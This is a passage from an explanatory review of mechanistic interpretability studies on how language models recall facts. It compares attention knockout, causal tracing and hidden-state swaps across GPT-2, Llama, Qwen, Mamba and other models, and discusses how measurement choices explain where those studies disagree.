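Attention produces the answer more often than MLP modules do, and it needs both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the correct word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state when the answer was extracted, so attention selects it from many associations rather than passing on a finished answer.

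This selection depends on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention modules the subject's hidden states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to half. But some associations seem to be stored in the attention weights. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, they found a head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". These links involve 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

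This complicates the original hypothesis, in which MLP modules supply the fact and attention copies it. The group found no such link for most extraction events, so the result doesn't justify replacing MLP storage with attention storage. The method also applies the weights to raw token embeddings, whereas a head in layer 37 normally receives a heavily processed hidden state.

### Attention knockout in newer models

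*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual InformationFlow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeats the knockout experiment in three sizes of GPT-2, three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. It also adapts the experiment to Mamba, a type of language model that replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. Mamba's update can be rewritten as a table of how strongly each token influences each later one, and setting an entry to zero blocks that influence.

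In all these models, blocking the path from the subject to the last token hurt recall most in layers somewhat above the middle. In Mamba, these layers were at a relative depth of about 0.7, close to GPT-2 XL's late site. The late transfer from the subject therefore doesn't seem to require a transformer.

The timing of the relation is less consistent. Blocking the relation mattered most in the early layers of GPT-2 but mainly in the later layers of Mamba. Endy and colleagues say that Llama and Mistral share the transformer pattern, but they don't include early transfer of the relation among the features these models have in common. They list only the late transfer from the subject, a weak effect of blocking the last token from itself, and, in nearly all of the models, reliance on the first token.

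Lu and colleagues found no clear order between the subject and the relation in Llama-3.2-3B. When they blocked six layers at a time, both mattered in layers 10 to 20. They defined the relation more narrowly, counting only informative words such as "religion" instead of every token outside the subject. The hidden state at the last token shows the order more clearly. For English prompts, a word for the relation ranked first there in 43.3% of cases at layer 16, and correct answers were most common at layer 21.

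In the multilingual models that Fierro and colleagues studied, information from the relation did not strictly arrive before information from the subject either. The effect of blocking the tokens outside the subject peaked twice in EuroLLM and mT5, once early and once late, and was present throughout the network in XGLM. But knockout only shows when the last token depends on a group of tokens. It doesn't identify what information they provide. Words such as "is in downtown" can also carry information about the Space Needle, because they have already attended to its name.

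A strong transfer from the subject does not guarantee a correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the vector that attention carries from the subject to the last token in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers, this vector was as large for false answers based on associations with the subject as for correct answers, but smaller for false answers that relied little on the subject.

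### Adding up partial answers

The three-step account suggests that the relation acts as a query that selects one fact about the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. Several mechanisms each favour a range of answers, and the model gives the correct one because they all favour it.

They measured how much each attention head adds directly to the logit of a possible answer o. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so its contribution can be divided between them. Apart from a scaling factor, token k contributes

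c(k, o) = A(k) × [v(k) · u(o)]

where A(k) is the attention weight, v(k) is the vector the head would transfer from that token at full weight, and u(o) is the vector the model uses to score o. Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens did. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads are in between.

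Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject even when the question isn't about them. For example, one raises the logit of "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right type, such as many countries, mostly regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last token mostly resemble relation heads, raising the logits of many possible answers without favouring the correct one.

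An invented example shows how this can work for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Possible answer | Added on the basis of the subject | Added on the basis of the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two sources identify Italy only when added together. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP modules 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered that logit.

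The balance depends on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution and measured how much the model's loss on the correct answer rose.

| End of the prompt | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| "is in the country of" | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| "plays in the league called the" | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
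| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The percentages are easier to compare within a row than between rows, because the starting loss differs. The samples are also small, with 106 handwritten prompts in total and 6 to 15 subjects for each of these relations.

These results suggest that causal tracing misses much of what happens at the late site. If an MLP module raises the logits of all countries regardless of the subject, it does so in the corrupted run too, and restoring its clean output changes little. MLP modules could therefore supply a large part of the answer's logit and still have a small indirect effect. The same applies to relation heads. Where late MLP outputs have a strong indirect effect, as in EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5, they must depend on the subject.

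Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though they checked only two relations in these models. In Pythia-6.9B, relation heads often favoured the correct answer. One favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the relation's tokens. This preference disappeared when the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject. Facts about the subject had therefore already reached the relation's tokens, and such indirect routes make attention knockout hard to interpret.

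The additive account doesn't rule out the relation also acting as a query. Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads that attended more to the subject when the information they supply was relevant to the question, but all of these heads concerned countries. Geva and colleagues' knockout results fit either account, because blocking the relation would lower the answer's probability whether the relation directs attention to the right fact or raises the logits of suitable answers.

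### Swapping the relation and the subject

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order more directly in four newer models by copying hidden states between clean prompts. For example, while the model processes "The capital of France is", Agarwal replaces the last token's hidden state at one layer with the one from "The official language of France is". If the model now answers "French", the copied state has determined the relation. To test the subject, Agarwal instead copies the state from "The capital of Japan is" and checks whether the answer changes to "Tokyo".

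He tested every second layer. The onset is the first tested layer where swaps succeed in more than 40% of cases both at that layer and at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Gap in layers | Gap as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
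| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 31% |

The relation takes control 10 to 16 layers before the subject does. This order holds in all four models at thresholds from 20% to 50%, but the gap ranges from 4 to 20 layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 40% to 50% moves the relation's onset from layer 6 to layer 14.

The answer "French" could also mean the copied state already contained the finished answer. Agarwal therefore copied states from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about France's capital. The model should answer "French" if the state carries only the relation and "Japanese" if it carries the finished answer. At the layer where the relation had the greatest influence, between 79% and 86% of answers were those expected if the state carried only the relation, and at most 11% were the other prompt's answer. The other prompt's answer became common only in later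 layers.

Fierro and colleagues had already found the same sequence with a similar swap. They copied the last token's state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". States from the middle layers could make the model answer "Berlin", and states from later layers could make it answer "Paris". They saw this in EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5, even though knockout had shown no strict order in these models.

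The subject's onset marks the point where the last token no longer depends much on further information from the name. Some information may arrive earlier, but after a swap, the layers above can still draw on "France" in the prompt and overwrite what the copied state contained about Japan. This may explain why Lu and colleagues found transfer from the subject in Llama-3.2-3B from about layer 10, well before Agarwal's onset at layer 18.

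Agarwal also compared swaps at the last token with swaps at the subject's token. In the early and middle layers, swapping the state at the subject changed the answer to match the new subject in 90% to 100% of cases. For example, replacing the state at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer to "Tokyo". Swaps at the last token in those layers succeeded in about 2.4% of cases (2 of 83). In the late layers, the success rate fell to 2% to 4% at the subject and rose to 88% to 97% at the last token.

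The high success rates at both ends are nearly guaranteed, because swapping the lowest state of a one-token name is almost the same as typing a different name, and the highest state at the last token determines the answer. The informative result is the layer where the answer stops depending on the subject token's state and starts depending on the last token's. This happens at or just after the subject onset in the table, which is at a relative depth of 0.63 to 0.75 in three of the models, close to GPT-2 XL's late attention peak at 0.67. In Qwen2.5-3B it happens much later, at 0.89.

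These results are good evidence that the two positions, and the order in which the relation and subject begin to determine the output, recur in four newer models. The results are less specific to factual recall, because only three of the eight kinds of prompt test facts about the world (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols). The other five test word forms or opposites, such as the past tense of "walk".

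The swaps replace whole hidden states, so they also can't show which modules recall the fact. The curves could look the same whether a model retrieves "Paris" in its early MLP modules or keeps only the country's identity at the subject and retrieves the capital through late attention.

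## Why the studies disagree

Two traces can disagree because the models recall facts differently or because the experimenters measured different things. Comparing the studies' designs alongside their results helps separate these causes.

The comparison includes one new study. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked why models that accept images often recall facts less well than the text-only models they are built on. They first located recall in the text-only models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Instead of restoring each module, they estimated the effect of doing so with a gradient. For a module output m at one token, the score is

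| Σₕ (∂L/∂mₕ) × [mₕ(clean) − mₕ(corrupted)] |

where h runs over the components of the vector and L is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved from the clean run.

In the table, "states" means single hidden states, and "modules" means attention and MLP outputs traced separately. A blank cell means the study does not report the value or that its design cannot measure it.

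| Study | Model | Layers | Facts | Restored | Window | Measure | Peak layer | Relative depth | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,000 | States | 1 | Probability | 15 | 31% | | |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,000 | Modules | 10 | Probability | 17 | 35% | MLP | Attention |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | 28 | Up to 1,000 | Modules | 10 | Probability | | | MLP | Attention |
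| Meng and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Up to 1,000 | Modules | 10 | Probability | | | MLP | Attention |
| Choe and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 100 | Modules | | Probability | 15 | 31% | MLP | |
| Choe and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 100 | Modules | | Probability | 3 | 19% | MLP | |
| Choe and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100 | Modules | | Probability | | | MLP | |
| Choe and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 100 | Modules | | Probability | 4 | 14% | Attention | |
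| Choe and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 100 | Modules | | Probability | | | Both | |
| Park and Jo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | At least 835 | Modules | 10 | Normalised probability | | | MLP | Attention |
| Park and Jo | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | At least 676 | Modules | 10 | Normalised probability | | | MLP, some attention | Attention |
| *Moir* | OLMo 2 7B, base | 32 | 52 | States | 1 | Normalised probability | 11 | 34% | | |
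| *Moir* | OLMo 2 7B, instruct | 32 | 51 | States | 1 | Normalised probability | 12 | 38% | | |
| *Moir* | Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 62 | States | 1 | Normalised probability | 4 | 13% | | |
| *Moir* | Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 32 | 58 | States | 1 | Normalised probability | 4 | 13% | | |
| *Moir* | Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 48 | States | 1 | Normalised probability | 8 | 22% | | |
| *Moir* | Qwen3-8B, instruct | 36 | 41 | States | 1 | Normalised probability | 14 | 39% | | |
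| Fierro and colleagues | EuroLLM | 42 | 2,332 in English | Modules | 5 | Logit | | | MLP | Both |
| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM | 32 | 1,812 in English | Modules | 4 | Logit | | | None found | Both |
| Fierro and colleagues | mT5 | 24 + 24 | 1,543 in English | Modules | 3 | Logit | | | MLP | Both |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 100 | Modules, estimated | 1 | KL divergence | | | Both | Both |
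| Venhoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 100 | Modules, estimated | 1 | KL divergence | | | Both | Both |

The counts for Park and Jo are sums over their confidence bins, which leave out facts with a clean probability below 0.1.

No two groups used exactly the same design. Most of the studies that trace modules separately do not report a peak layer, and *Moir*, which reports the most peak layers, does not trace modules. The evidence about depth and the evidence about modules therefore come largely from different experiments.

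### Which models have a middle-layer site

Hidden-state peaks are the easiest to compare because they involve no restoration window. The last two columns below show how sharp each peak is, based on the layers where the effect is at least 90% of its maximum.

| Model | Peak | Layers near the maximum | Their relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 15/48 = 31% | | |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 11/32 = 34% | 8 and 10 to 13 | 25% to 41% |
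| OLMo 2 7B, instruct | 12/32 = 38% | 11 and 12 | 34% to 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 4/32 = 13% | 3, 4 and 6 | 9% to 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 4/32 = 13% | 3 to 5 | 9% to 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 8/36 = 22% | 8 | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 14/36 = 39% | 14 and 15 | 39% to 42% |

If "middle layers" means the middle third of the network, the phrase fits OLMo 2 and the instruct version of Qwen3. GPT-2 XL, the model it originally described, falls just below that range. A looser definition that starts at 30% of the network's depth includes GPT-2 XL but still excludes Llama 3.1 and the base version of Qwen3.

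The gap between OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 is probably a real difference between the models. Both have 32 layers, and *Moir* traced them with the same procedure. The two models' near-peak layers don't overlap, even in the base models, where the peaks are broader. Sun and colleagues also found an early site in Llama 3 in their multilingual traces.

However, a peak this low in the network may reflect less processing than one at layer 11. In the base version of Llama 3.1, the hidden state at layer 0 already has an effect of 0.199, or 70% of the maximum. Much of the effect of restoration there may come from supplying the identity of the name's last token. In the instruct version, layer 0 reaches 39% of the maximum, so the layers above add more.

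Differences of two or three layers deserve little weight. Even in the original study of GPT-2 XL, the peaks for hidden states and MLP windows are two layers apart. *Moir* lists the GPT-2 XL peak from earlier work as "about 20", which would put it at 42% of the model's depth. That figure matches neither of the peaks Meng and colleagues report.

### Probability and logits

Logits do not convert linearly into probabilities, so the same recovery can look small or large depending on where it starts.

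Suppose only two answers are possible, and noise leaves the correct one 4 logits below the other, with a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a middle token of the name recovers 2 logits, and restoring the last token recovers 4, so the last token has twice the effect when measured in logits. Restoring the middle token raises the correct answer's probability to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 points, while restoring the last token raises it to 50%, a gain of 48.2 points. Measured in probability, the last token seems almost five times as important.

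Zhang and Nanda found that the last subject token in GPT-2 XL looks more important when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. They restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers at every token, using 145 pairs of factual prompts, and divided the total effect at the last subject token by that at the middle subject tokens. With noise on the subject, the ratio was 1.74 for probability but 0.77 for logit difference. When they replaced the subject with another real name, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. The last subject token therefore stood out in the original finding partly because of the measure used.

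Fierro and colleagues found that the choice between probabilities and logits also changed how important different modules appeared. With probabilities, but not with logits, attention at the last subject token of EuroLLM seemed to matter more than MLP modules at the end of the prompt. This could explain some of the disagreement about late MLP modules, since most of the other studies use probability. It is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Fierro and colleagues also traced GPT-2 XL with logits and still describe attention as dominant at the late site in English models.

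A logit by itself can also mislead, because a module that raises the logits of all countries equally raises the correct country's logit without increasing its lead over the others. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* shows how to check where a change in this difference comes from. Restoring the contribution of expert 69 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base improved the logit difference by 0.463, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the true answer and 0.069 from a lower logit for the false one. In CounterFact, the false answer is of the same type as the true one, so this expert was not simply raising the logit of every answer of that type.

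Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides modules that make the correct answer less likely. If noise has already reduced the answer's probability to 1%, such a module can lower it by at most one percentage point. Negative effects like those at the earlier subject tokens of GPT-NeoX could therefore exist in other models without showing up in their traces.

Logits also help when researchers normalise an effect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses a logit-based measure for its restoration experiments because this measure varies more smoothly and makes the normalised score more stable.

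### Raw and normalised effects

Normalisation can change which module appears to have the largest effect, even when the traces are identical. In this invented example, a model recalls two facts, and the effects are in percentage points.

| | Total effect | Attention, raw | MLP, raw | Attention, normalised | MLP, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 60 | 30 | 12 | 50% | 20% |
| Fact B | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 10% | 80% |
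| Average | | 15.25 | 8 | 30% | 50% |

Attention leads in the raw average, which fact A dominates, and the MLP modules lead in the normalised one.

For any single fact, normalisation divides the attention and MLP effects by the same number, so it can't change which is larger. It can change which is larger on average only if the balance between the two differs between facts with large gaps and facts with small ones. Park and Jo show that the height of the peak varies with confidence, but they do not break this down by module. Anyone with the original traces could resolve this for a given model by publishing both the normalised and unnormalised averages.

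### Which facts enter the sample

Most of the studies keep only facts that the model completes correctly, but *Moir* also includes facts that the model gets wrong. This difference affects how deep in the model a study locates recall.

| | Facts | Effect at layer 5 | Effect at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Facts it does not know | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| Average over all 100 | 100 | 13.2 | 16 |

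A study that includes only the facts the model recalls correctly finds a peak at layer 5, and one that includes all the facts finds it at layer 15. Two models that work the same way could show a similar difference in peak layer if one recalls more of the facts correctly.

In Zhang and Nanda's comparison of measures, GPT-2 XL completed only 49% of the prompts correctly. Their contrast between probability and logit difference still holds, because they measured both on the same prompts, but the exact ratios might differ for facts that GPT-2 XL knows.

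Requiring correct answers creates a different problem, because each model then gets its own sample. The study of individual experts needed prompts with single-token answers and a large enough gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Finding 256 usable facts meant going through 390 CounterFact records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B. The study therefore treats the two models as separate case studies, not as a controlled comparison.

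The main patterns have sometimes held when the sample of facts changed. The early site in GPT-J looked much the same with facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly as with facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. The expert study repeated its analysis with looser filters and 512 facts per model. Only 15 of the facts in its new test set had been in the old one, but the results for the two models still differed in the same way.

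Exact peak layers are less stable. In Mixtral, the same study selected layer 19 of 32 because restoring expert outputs at the end of the prompt had the largest effect there on one set of 128 facts. On a second set of 128, layer 21 had a slightly larger effect than layer 19 (0.496 compared with 0.457). The peaks in *Moir* are based on 41 to 62 facts, so chance could plausibly move them by a layer or two.

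### Noise and window width

Noise of "three standard deviations" varies between studies because some measure the spread over subject tokens and others over the whole embedding matrix or a body of text. Venhoff and colleagues tuned the multiplier for each model, testing values from 1 to 10. The type of corruption can matter even more. With a five-layer window, Zhang and Nanda found a clear MLP peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL under noise, but hardly any peak when they swapped in another name. Across window sizes, the peaks under noise were two to five times as high as those under name swapping. The width of the window can also determine which type of module shows the larger effect, because short windows favour a module whose effect is concentrated in one layer. Suppose the attention module at layer 4 contributes 10 points, and the MLP modules at layers 0 to 9 contribute 2 points each. If the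 effects add up, a three-layer window around layer 4 gives attention 10 points and MLP modules 6, but a window covering all ten layers gives attention 10 and MLP modules 20.

### The conflict over Qwen

The Qwen results show how these choices combine. Choe and colleagues describe its recall as centred on early attention, while Park and Jo find mainly an MLP site with a weaker attention effect. *Moir* restores only hidden states, so its results can't settle the disagreement. It also traces Qwen3, a later generation than the Qwen2.5 models in the other two studies.

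Much of the conflict comes from comparing models of different sizes. The clearest evidence for attention comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Park and Jo traced a 7-billion-parameter model. Choe and colleagues also traced a model of that size and report that its attention and MLP modules contribute jointly. The two groups therefore agree that both modules have an early effect in the larger model. They differ over whether the MLP effect is the main one, though Choe and colleagues do not rank the two modules at this size. One group used the base version and the other the instruct version, which could explain a small difference in the balance between the modules.

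Venhoff and colleagues also found early effects of both modules, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and in the Llama models they tested, so by their measure early attention does not distinguish Qwen from Llama. Their method is well suited to finding modules that matter but less suited to ranking them. It combines all the tokens of the name, so it includes attention at earlier subject tokens as well as the last one. It does not separate effects that help the answer from those that harm it, and KL divergence is affected by changes in the probability of any possible next token. An early attention module that helps the model recognise a name as a person's could score highly without helping much to recover the particular fact.

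The samples could explain part of the remaining difference. Park and Jo's sample is much larger, but it is drawn from facts that GPT-2 XL knows, so it excludes facts that only Qwen knows. If Qwen relies more on attention to recall those facts, which neither study tests, excluding them would make the MLP modules look more important.

The studies may also disagree because only Park and Jo normalise their averages, and raw and normalised averages could give different rankings. Both groups measure probability rather than logits, and both set the noise at three standard deviations of the subject embeddings, so these choices can't explain the conflict.

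Window size is harder to rule out as a cause, because Choe and colleagues do not state how many layers they restored. If they restored fewer than Park and Jo's ten, their results would have favored attention, whose effect in Qwen is concentrated in unusually few layers.

None of this explains the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 0.5- and 3-billion-weight versions show joint effects of both modules, so the cause isn't simply that attention matters more in smaller models. The distilled version is not an independent case. Nobody else in the table traced this size, and the pattern persisted when Choe and colleagues used single-token names. It could come from a peculiarity of one training run or from how the group measured it. Tracing the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models on the same facts with ten-layer windows, and reporting both probability and logit difference, would show which.
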